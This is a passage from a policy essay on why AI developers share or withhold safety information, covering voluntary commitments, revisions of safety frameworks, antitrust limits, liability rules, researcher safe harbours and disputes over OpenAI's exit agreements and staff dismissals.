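The game concerns speed, but its result about delay also applies to agreements to share safety information. If several developers promise to tell one another about incidents, the promise is weaker the longer one of them can hide an incident. Information sharing is in some ways harder to police than speed, because a hidden test result may never come to light, whereas a developer that races will eventually release a more capable model that its rivals can see. The firms in the game also all fear the same disaster, while the harm from a hidden flaw may fall on the developer's customers instead. And if the others punish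 concealment by refusing to share, they make everyone less safe, including themselves.

An agreement on the pace of AI development also depends on an agreement to share information. Developers have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless they can find out what that rival has built internally.

### How developers have kept their public promises

Developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and researchers have tried to measure how well developers keep them. Unlike with a contract, there is usually no customer or partner who can sue or cancel a deal when a developer breaks one of these promises, so they show what happens when a promise rests mainly on reputation.

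*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The researchers divided the promises into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had taken them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Scores for sharing information varied widely.

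| Promised action | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Some companies with low scores may have kept their promises without saying so publicly. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not distinguish these companies from any that broke their word.

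In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ for Anthropic to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let others download and modify their models.

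The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh's game suggests why unconditional promises are fragile. At a moderate level of risk, a firm loses by slowing down alone, so it will later want to escape a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. A conditional promise is easier to keep but of little use unless the companies can check on one another.

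Developers can also change a promise without making the change obvious. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. The main estimate covers eight revisions that came with some explanation. In these revisions, 64% of the important changes could not be fully identified from the developer's explanation. For about half of those changes, the explanation mentioned the general area, but 30% of all important changes were not mentioned at all.

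Across all twelve revisions in the main sample, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments in their accounts of the revisions, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of research, from a danger threshold, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

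Zhu coded the changes with help from language models and used only language models to check the results. Their ratings often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change. The main pattern held up in those checks, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The study does not show that developers meant to hide anything. Anyone can compare the published versions, and Anthropic has made this easier by publishing marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, though not of the largest.

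It is harder to check whether developers do what their frameworks promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of this were still limited, partly because little information was public and there were no standard independent audits. In the earlier formula, the chance of discovery is often low, and a developer may lose little even when somebody notices a broken promise. A negotiated contract with a large customer could raise both the chance of discovery and the developer's loss if it gave the customer inspection rights and a reason to use them.

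### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

Competitors that want a firm agreement with one another also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition.

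An agreement to slow AI development could look like a limit on output. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

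The companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption easily. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the administration believes they want protection from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

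In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases for safety reasons needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify agreements that reduced competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

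Sharing information about flaws and incidents is usually less risky than agreeing on speed, because it need not limit what anyone sells. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even a mistaken fear of investigation can still discourage useful cooperation. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats and flaws. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

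Companies would better understand the limits on cooperation between competitors if the government explained them. The antitrust agencies' guidelines on the subject date from 2000, and Felstead says they represented the agencies' position only until 2024. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on an update in July.

To police an agreement on the pace of AI development, rivals would need the information that is most sensitive under antitrust law. A developer checking whether a competitor was cheating would want to see the competitor's unreleased models and perhaps its release plans, the same information companies would need to coordinate against their customers. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by inspecting each company separately and reporting only whether it had kept its promise. Using an evaluator would not make an unlawful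 slowdown lawful, and courts generally will not enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. But an evaluator could make cheating on a lawful agreement to report incidents or dangerous capabilities easier to detect, without showing competitors one another's plans.

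## What happens when the people at risk are not parties to the contract?

Two companies can bargain sensibly and still keep information secret that would save other people far more than it costs to reveal. When they negotiate over a test result, they weigh the cost of revealing it against its value to themselves. They have no reason to count its value to third parties, who are affected by the deal but did not sign it.

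Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can break into a common brand of office router unless the owner changes one setting. A deployer that owns a few of these routers would gain 3 from a warning. A thousand other businesses that own them, and have no dealings with the developer, would gain 20 in total. Revealing the result would cost the developer 4 in staff time and lost sales. The deployer will pay at most 3, so the developer says nothing, and everyone together misses out on a net gain of 19.

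Let *b* be the value of the information to the contracting parties, *e* its value to everyone else and *c* the cost of revealing it. The parties disclose when *b* > *c*, but society gains when *b* + *e* > *c*. A contract therefore withholds information that ought to come out whenever

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*.

Giving the deployer a right to know would not help if the deployer could sell that right. The developer would offer the deployer between 3 and 4 to waive it, leaving both companies better off. The same waiver avoided a wasteful disclosure when nobody else had a stake in the result. Here it costs the other router owners 20, and only a mandatory rule would prevent the waiver.

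Bargaining can also lead to too much information being shared. Suppose a developer could sell a customer details of an attack that nobody yet knows how to stop. The details are worth 10 to the customer and cost the developer 4 to share, but they would probably leak and do 15 of damage to outsiders. The two companies would gain 6 between them, leaving a net loss of 9 once the damage is counted. An externality is therefore a reason for somebody to weigh outsiders' interests, which will sometimes mean keeping information secret.

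### Paying for silence

Better enforcement normally makes contracts more useful, but it can hurt bystanders when the contract is a promise to keep quiet. Suppose a customer discovers the router attack without the developer's help. Publishing it would bring the customer 1 in good publicity and cost the developer 4. The developer can offer the customer 2 to say nothing, which leaves the developer 2 better off and the customer 1 better off, while the other router owners lose 20. If courts refused to enforce the promise, the customer could take the money and publish anyway, so the developer would have little reason to pay. (It might still buy silence in yearly instalments, which the customer would lose by talking.)

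Companies often buy silence when they settle lawsuits. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models how this affects product safety. In the model, a firm buys a production technology without knowing how safe its product will be. The firm learns the true accident rate from the complaints of customers hurt in the first period. It then either keeps the technology or pays for a new one, whose safety is again uncertain. Customers in the second period also know the accident rate if the firm settles claims openly, but if it settles in secret, they have to infer the rate from the price and the firm's decision to keep the technology.

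The firm keeps its technology if the chance of using the product without an accident is at least

μ − *t*/(*NL*),

where μ is the average safety of a new technology, *t* is the price of one, *N* is the number of customers and *L* is the full cost of an injury to the customer and the firm, including the cost of settling. Secrecy stops injured customers from comparing notes, so fewer of them can prove that the product hurt them. Fewer claims mean lower legal costs, which reduces *L* and with it the standard the firm applies. For example, let μ be 0.9 and let a new technology cost 12 per customer. If an injury costs 150 with open settlements and 120 with secret ones, the firm replaces anything below 0.82 in the first case and anything below 0.80 in the second. It would keep a technology with a safety of 0.81 only if it could settle in secret.

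Secrecy also changes what customers buy. In the main version of the model, safer products have higher prices, but customers who cannot see the accident rate are wary of high prices. The safest products therefore lose the most sales, and the average safety of what people buy falls even if secrecy doesn't weaken any lawsuits.

This wariness gives the firm a reason to be open. Daughety and Reinganum found that when secrecy does little to weaken lawsuits, the firm would pay an auditor to prove it is hiding nothing. The more claims secrecy defeats, the less the firm will pay, and it may prefer secrecy even if the auditor is free. Market pressure therefore encourages openness mainly when the firm has little to gain from secrecy.

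The customers also have to know that settlements may be secret, or they won't be wary. A business choosing an AI model may never think to ask whether the developer has paid earlier customers to keep quiet.

When the model includes bystanders, the firm keeps technologies it ought to replace, whether it settles openly or in secret. Injuries that bystanders cannot prove in court cost the firm nothing, and unlike customers, bystanders cannot respond by paying less for the product. Bystanders may even do better under secrecy if it barely weakens lawsuits, because wary customers buy less, which exposes fewer people to the danger. If secrecy greatly weakens lawsuits, bystanders would probably prefer openness, but this is also when the firm and its customers are most likely to prefer secrecy.

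In 2000 a Remington 700 rifle went off as a mother released its safety catch to unload it, and the shot killed her nine-year-old son, Gus Barber. According to the National Consumers League's *An end to secret settlements could save lives*, Remington 700s had by then injured more than 100 people and killed two dozen, and secret settlements had hidden the cases. The League campaigns against such settlements, and one case cannot show how often they hide a danger like this.

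Defenders of confidential settlements argue that they help parties agree, save court time and prevent frivolous copycat lawsuits. *Illuminating Secrecy*, an economic analysis in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes their view of such a settlement as "a mutually beneficial pay-for-silence bargain". The bargain may well benefit both sides, but Gus Barber's family had no part in the earlier settlements.

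A ban on secret settlements would have to cover private confidentiality agreements as well as court orders. Daughety and Reinganum warn that if judges only stopped sealing settlements, companies would write the same secrecy terms into ordinary contracts, which judges rarely see.

### Why bystanders cannot simply join the bargain

In principle, the other router owners could cover the gap between the 3 the deployer offers and the 4 the developer wants. The thousand businesses would need to add a little over 1 in total, or about 0.001 each, for a warning worth 0.02 to each of them.

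One obstacle is the number of businesses. If finding and negotiating with each one costs 0.02, reaching all of them costs 20, which is more than the 19 that everyone stands to gain. Krier's AI agents might cut this cost to almost nothing. But each business would benefit from a public warning whether or not it had paid, so an agent acting in its interest would try to let others pay. The developer could sell the warning privately, but buyers could pass it on. Repairing the model or stopping a dangerous test would also protect everyone, regardless of who paid.

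Arrow's disclosure problem also arises here, on a larger scale. The owners do not know that there is a warning to buy. Anyone who wanted to organise them would have to explain why, and an explanation such as "change this setting on your router" would already give them the warning.

Some of the people at risk cannot take part in a contract. A developer that lets the public download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies, and somebody may misuse one years later. The victims may be children today, or not yet born. Adults today can speak for them, but have less reason to pay for their safety than for their own.

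Donors can fill part of the gap by in effect buying information on behalf of bystanders, as METR's donors do. But donors get little more from the information than people who pay nothing, so this funding depends on their generosity.

### When ten firms cannot agree

Bargaining can fail even when the people affected are few, well informed and used to negotiating. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that replace workers with AI. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm in the industry sells less. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. This harm is economic and doesn't come from dangerous models, but the bargaining problem is similar to the one for AI safety risks.

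If *M* of *N* equal firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each member automates a share

(*s* − *ℓM*/*N*)/*k*

of its jobs. Here *s* is the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* is the resulting loss of sales across the industry, and *k* measures how fast the difficulty of automating rises. Suppose there are ten firms, *k* is 1, and for every 100 of wages that AI replaces, a firm saves 60 and the industry loses 40 in sales.

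| Firms in the agreement | Share of jobs each member automates |
|---|---|
| None | 56% (every firm, acting alone) |
| 5 | 40% |
| 9 | 24% |
| 10 | 20% |

Only an agreement among all ten firms reaches the level that is best for the industry, but each firm would gain more by breaking it. A firm with a wage bill of 100 gains 2 if all ten stop at 20% and loses about 4.5 if all ten go to 56%. If it goes to 56% while the others stop at 20%, it gains about 8.5.

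Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot observe how far their rivals have automated, that no single firm does enough damage to be worth negotiating with, and that punishing a firm for cheating comes too late because automation is hard to reverse. They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, which free negotiation would not change. Their conclusion holds for informal promises, but a contract that courts could enforce against all ten firms would remove the gain from cheating. Each firm would still prefer to stay out while the others signed. If nine firms agree on 24%, the tenth gains about 7 by staying out and 2 by joining.

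One alternative to bargaining is a tax on automation, set at the loss each firm imposes on the others. To collect it, the government would need to know how much each firm had automated. Proponents of the tax point out that a tax authority can demand and audit payroll records, which rival firms cannot do. So even this alternative depends on mandatory disclosure.

### Making developers pay for the harm

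The main reply is that bystanders do not need a contract, because tort law lets injured people sue. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, bystanders' losses become part of the developers' costs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, makes this case in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He also sees a practical advantage, since the government would not have to know which precautions make an AI system safe. Developers, who have most of the expertise, would have to work that out.

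The reply is strong where injured people can win their cases. Suppose the other router owners expect to lose 25 if they get no warning and 5 if they get one. If the developer must compensate them fully, silence costs it 25. Disclosure costs it 4, minus the 3 that the deployer pays, plus 5 in remaining claims, for a total of 6. The developer will therefore publish the warning even without a disclosure law. If victims are equally likely to win whether or not it publishes, it will still publish as long as their chance of winning is above one in 20.

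Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

The same thing can happen with a warning. Suppose the warning would prevent a 2% chance of a disaster that costs bystanders 1,000, an expected loss of 20. A developer with assets of 40 can lose only 40, so its own expected loss is 0.8. Adding the 3 that the deployer would pay gives 3.8, which is less than the disclosure cost of 4, so the developer stays silent. A developer with assets of more than 50 would disclose, even though 50 is only a twentieth of the damage. A developer that cannot pay in full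 may therefore still disclose, but much smaller weaknesses elsewhere in the system are enough to prevent it. The largest developers can probably pay for most accidents, so the problem mainly concerns small companies and catastrophes.

The liability rule also affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence does more to encourage care when a company cannot pay in full, because a careful company escapes liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability,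 either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release if the riskier one is more profitable. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses because some harms would be too large to pay for. If an AI system did moderate harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the disaster that did not happen. In his illustration, releasing a system carries a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity, which amounts to 100 expected deaths plus about 8,000. At $10 million a life, the figure his interviewer attributes to American regulators, the developer would owe about $81 billion, spread over whatever smaller cases reached court.

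The proposal would make developers pay while they still can, and juries would only have to be right on average. But courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far the damages can exceed the victim's loss. An $81 billion award might also bankrupt the developer, which would again leave it unable to pay in full. According to Weil, insurance policies tended to cover no more than around $10 billion. He would not rely on liability alone, and accepts that the law might also require particular safety measures.

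Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would instead make **other developers pay** what the responsible one cannot. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Suppose the silent developer in the earlier example has four rivals, each also with assets of 40. Under this rule, the rivals face a 2% chance of losing 160 between them, so together they would pay up to 3.2 for the warning. Adding the 3 from the deployer and the 0.8 that the developer saves itself brings the total to 7, which is enough to get the warning disclosed. The rule gives rivals, who are few and expert, a financial reason to bargain for warnings that protect bystanders.

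Friedman expects rival developers to monitor one another and to agree on safety practices and audits, but they can do this only if they know what to ask about. He acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find anyone liable. The scheme could also give developers a shared interest in hiding evidence after an accident, because all of them would pay if the victims won.

### Would liability make developers hide more?

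Ramakrishnan argues that publishing a test result would often help the victims' lawyers, contrary to the assumption in the warning example. A developer's own tests can show that its model caused an injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Such knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Careful records may help a developer prove that it took reasonable care, but they also give the victims' lawyers something to challenge.

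The router owners in the earlier example expect to lose 25 without a warning and 5 with one. If the developer says nothing, we assume that few of them can trace their losses to its model and that they have a 10% chance of winning in court. If it publishes, we assume the chance rises to 80%. Silence then costs the developer 2.5 on average (10% of 25). Publishing costs it 5 on average, which is 1 after the deployer's payment plus 4 in expected damages (80% of 5). The developer therefore stays silent, although publishing would still save everyone together 19.

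A developer may go further and avoid creating the evidence, for example by not running a test whose result might count against it. Ramakrishnan also points out that a developer that offers a model through its own service can keep logs that may later show who misused the model. If it releases the weights for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to prove which model an attacker used. Requiring victims to prove what caused their harm can therefore favour the riskier kind of release. Negligence law offsets this a little, because a jury might find the release itself careless.

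Strict liability would not remove developers' incentive to withhold safety information. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and evidence of recklessness would still increase what a jury awards. Weil's near-miss damages could strengthen that incentive, because a report as frank as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach would give plaintiffs much of what they need to argue that the next incident could have been a catastrophe.

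Ramakrishnan relies mostly on legal reasoning and experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products. He does not measure how AI developers respond to lawsuits. In those other industries, regulators can often require testing or disclosure regardless of the risk of a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI, which cites the company's own admissions, is only one example that fits his argument.

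Lawsuits can also uncover information. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Claims like these encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to find out how a developer made its decisions, although a confidential settlement can keep what they find from the public. Some courts have also made it easier to sue a company that failed to warn of a risk. An injured person often cannot prove that a warning would have changed anything, so these courts presume that it would have. This gives companies less reason to stay silent, but only when victims can find out that the risk existed.

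Legislatures could penalise silence directly. Ramakrishnan discusses options including extra damages when a developer fails to discover and disclose harm it has caused, or fails to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could become personally liable for not hiring evaluators. In the router example, the penalty for silence would have to exceed 25, on top of ordinary damages of 25, because the silent developer has only a 10% chance of paying. A developer already close to bankruptcy might ignore even a penalty of that size.

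He concludes that such changes would probably not be enough, and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must empower independent people to check that they do. In 2024 he argued that regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but he has changed his mind because, he writes, "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging."

### Where contracts can still be enough

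Dean Ball, who would let contracts replace much of tort law, thinks AI safety advocates pay too much attention to harm to uninvolved people. He says contracts can address some of this harm, but accepts that they do not address catastrophes. A contract can protect outsiders even when that isn't its purpose. A hospital that insists on knowing how often a model misreads scans is partly protecting itself from lawsuits by patients, who benefit without having seen the contract.

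Under the formula at the start of this section, outsiders' gains do not affect the outcome if the parties' own gains exceed the cost. In the router example, disclosure would be worth 4 to the deployer if it received just over a sixth of the total benefit of 23. If revealing the result cost only 2, the deployer would buy it for its own use, but the other owners would benefit only if someone passed the warning on.

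Contracts are most reliable for obtaining facts about how well a model does the customer's own work. If a model adds up invoices wrongly, or an update slows it down, the customer bears most of the loss and has a strong reason to ask about such problems. The same is true of a flaw that exposes only the customer's own files, and of many facts about price, reliability and compatibility. In these cases the effects on people outside the contract are small, and a disclosure law would add little for customers who can bargain.

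Relying on contracts for disclosure is harder when a product affects the deployer's clients. A bank has contracts with its clients and may have to compensate them for a model's mistakes, so it will want to know about those mistakes in advance. But a job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects usually has no contract with the employer or the developer, and may never learn that a model was involved. The employer may care about losing good candidates, but it has much less reason to care about the applicants' lost wages.

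Customers usually bear only a tiny share of the harm from dangerous capabilities, and even a bank worried about hacking considers only attacks on itself. Weaknesses that many models share also put outsiders at risk. The problem is most extreme when a developer tests unreleased models, because those models have no customers and an accident like July's harms mainly outsiders.

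## What does unequal bargaining power change?

Developers usually have more bargaining power than the people who want their safety information, but on Coase's reasoning this should affect only the price. In the earlier example, a test result was worth 10 to the deployer and cost the developer 4 to reveal. The deployer sees the result in either case, but pays nearly 10 if the developer can dictate terms and little more than 4 if the deployer can.

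This argument assumes that the stronger side knows what the information is worth to the other. Suppose a developer offers a safety report to many deployers. Half value it at 10 and half at 3, and supplying each one costs 2. The developer can't tell them apart, so it sets a single price. At 10, half of them buy, and the developer makes 8 on each sale, or an average of 4 per deployer. At 3, they all buy, but the developer makes only 1 on each sale. It therefore charges 10, and half the deployers go without a report that is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

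The developer would do the same whenever more than one deployer in eight valued the report at 10. Deployers who value it less cannot get a discount by saying so, because the others would make the same claim. Offering a cheaper summary may not help either. Suppose the summary also costs 2 to supply, and is worth 3 to the low-value deployers and 6 to the rest. If it sells for 3, the high-value deployers can gain 3 by switching to it, so the developer can charge at most 7 for the full report. Its average profit falls from 4 to 3, so it does better selling only the full report.

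If the deployers could set the price, each would offer slightly more than 2 and get the report. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy.

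With a legal right to the report, everyone would get it. In the example, this creates a gain of 1 for each deployer that the price had shut out. But if those deployers valued the report at only 1, supplying it would create a loss of 1 for each.

### Customers who are poor, inattentive or dependent

The loss is larger when customers cannot pay what the report is worth to them. To the developer, a start-up with only 3 to spend looks the same as a deployer that values the report at 3. If the report would save the start-up 10, shutting the start-up out wastes 8.

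Customers may also overlook the terms. Suppose a promise to report incidents is worth 10 to each customer and costs the developer 4. A developer that adds the promise and raises its price by 5 has improved its offer, but anyone who skips the contract sees only the higher price. If most customers skip it, the developer does better to leave the promise out. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

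In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect the rest, because a seller that cannot tell which buyers are careful has to offer good terms to everyone. This is less likely to work for AI. Businesses probably read contracts more carefully than shoppers do, but the most careful customers are large companies with lawyers, and developers negotiate with them separately, so their care does little to improve the standard contract.

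A customer can lose bargaining power once it has spent money on a product that depends on one supplier. Suppose a deployer spends 6 building a product around one model, and then needs a test result that is worth 10 to it and costs the developer 2 to supply. After both costs, the project would produce a total gain of 2. But the deployer cannot recover its 6 by the time the two sides bargain, so they divide the 8 by which the result's value exceeds the cost of supplying it. An even split sets the price at 6 and leaves the deployer with 4, which is 2 less than it spent. A deployer that foresees this will not build the product. Agreeing at the start on a price between 2 and 4 would solve the problem, but the deployer may not yet know which results it will need.

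### Small deployers and European contract law

A small deployer can face all these difficulties at once. It accepts the standard contract, which in TermScout's sample seldom included even a documentation warranty. Two European Union laws change such contracts.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the seller of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the seller needs to comply with the Act. The developer of an AI model used in the screening software would be one of these suppliers. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

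The article strengthens a small company's position by requiring the large supplier to agree to provide information. The two sides still negotiate the price and the details, so the supplier could charge heavily for its help. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but nobody has to use them. The article also does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, small deployers have to rely on a separate duty that requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for businesses that build on them.

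The Data Act takes the opposite approach and strikes out unfair terms. If one business imposes a term on another about data access, data use or liability for breaching data-related obligations, that term does not bind the weaker side when it grossly departs from good commercial practice. A term that excludes liability for gross negligence, for example, is always unfair. The rule applies to contracts made after 12 September 2025, and from September 2027 it will also cover some older long-term contracts.

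The Data Act's rule on unfair terms applies only if the customer tried to negotiate the term and failed, although the supplier has to prove that it did not impose the term. A business that clicked "accept" without asking for any changes may therefore get no protection. The rule might let a deployer challenge a clause that denied it the logs of its own AI agents. It would be much harder to use against a contract that contains no promise to report incidents, because the Act lets courts remove unfair terms but not add missing ones. The rule also does not cover the price or the main subject of the contract.

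### Researchers and terms of service

Independent researchers have even less to bargain with than small customers. Many study a model through an ordinary account, which the developer can close. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards covers much of what a researcher would do to test them. Such a ban can also discourage publication, because publishing results may mean admitting a breach of contract. Some database companies have gone further and forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose results Oracle objected to.

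Researchers can freely test many models whose weights are public, but developers offer most of the strongest models only through their own services. A researcher could ask each developer for permission to test its models, but has little to offer in return, because the findings will mainly benefit the public and may embarrass the developer. Developers also run programmes that give researchers access, but then the developers decide who examines their models.

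In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers two protections. In a **legal safe harbour**, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. In a **technical safe harbour**, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. A university or another independent body could vet applicants, so that the developer doesn't choose its own critics. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after seeing a draft of their proposal, extended its existing protection for security researchers to some model safety research.

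A safe harbour is a standing offer to every qualified researcher, which avoids hundreds of separate negotiations. It could also protect the wrong people, since someone trying to get weapon instructions from a model can claim to be testing it. Requiring researchers to tell the developer first and withhold dangerous details reduces this risk but also delays public warnings.

As long as the safe harbour is voluntary, the developer writes it and can withdraw it. A law could make it mandatory, but it would have to limit developers' power to close researchers' accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not do. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from a ban on bypassing software locks. It found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms.

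### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside the company does, but they have usually promised to keep the company's secrets. Companies have good reasons to ask for that promise, because a leaked design can help a rival or an attacker, and a company that could not trust its staff would tell them less. But a company can also use the promise, and its power over people's jobs and pay, to hide facts that outsiders need.

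In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, according to another extract, which Willison quotes. This equity was often worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reports that some employees had only a week to decide.

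In the router example, the developer had to offer a customer more than the customer would gain by speaking. OpenAI did not have to offer new money for the silence these agreements required, because it could threaten to take back pay that people had already earned. If everybody signed, their silence cost it almost nothing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

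OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message telling former employees that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Quartz reports that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. The company apologised in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the equity provision, although Gizmodo reports that he had signed documents with such terms.

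Publicity gained employees what most could not have negotiated alone. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

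### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

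OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that the company did not say what each person had done or connect the dismissals to METR. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

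The researchers published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in social media posts:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he was working on it.
- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
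- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

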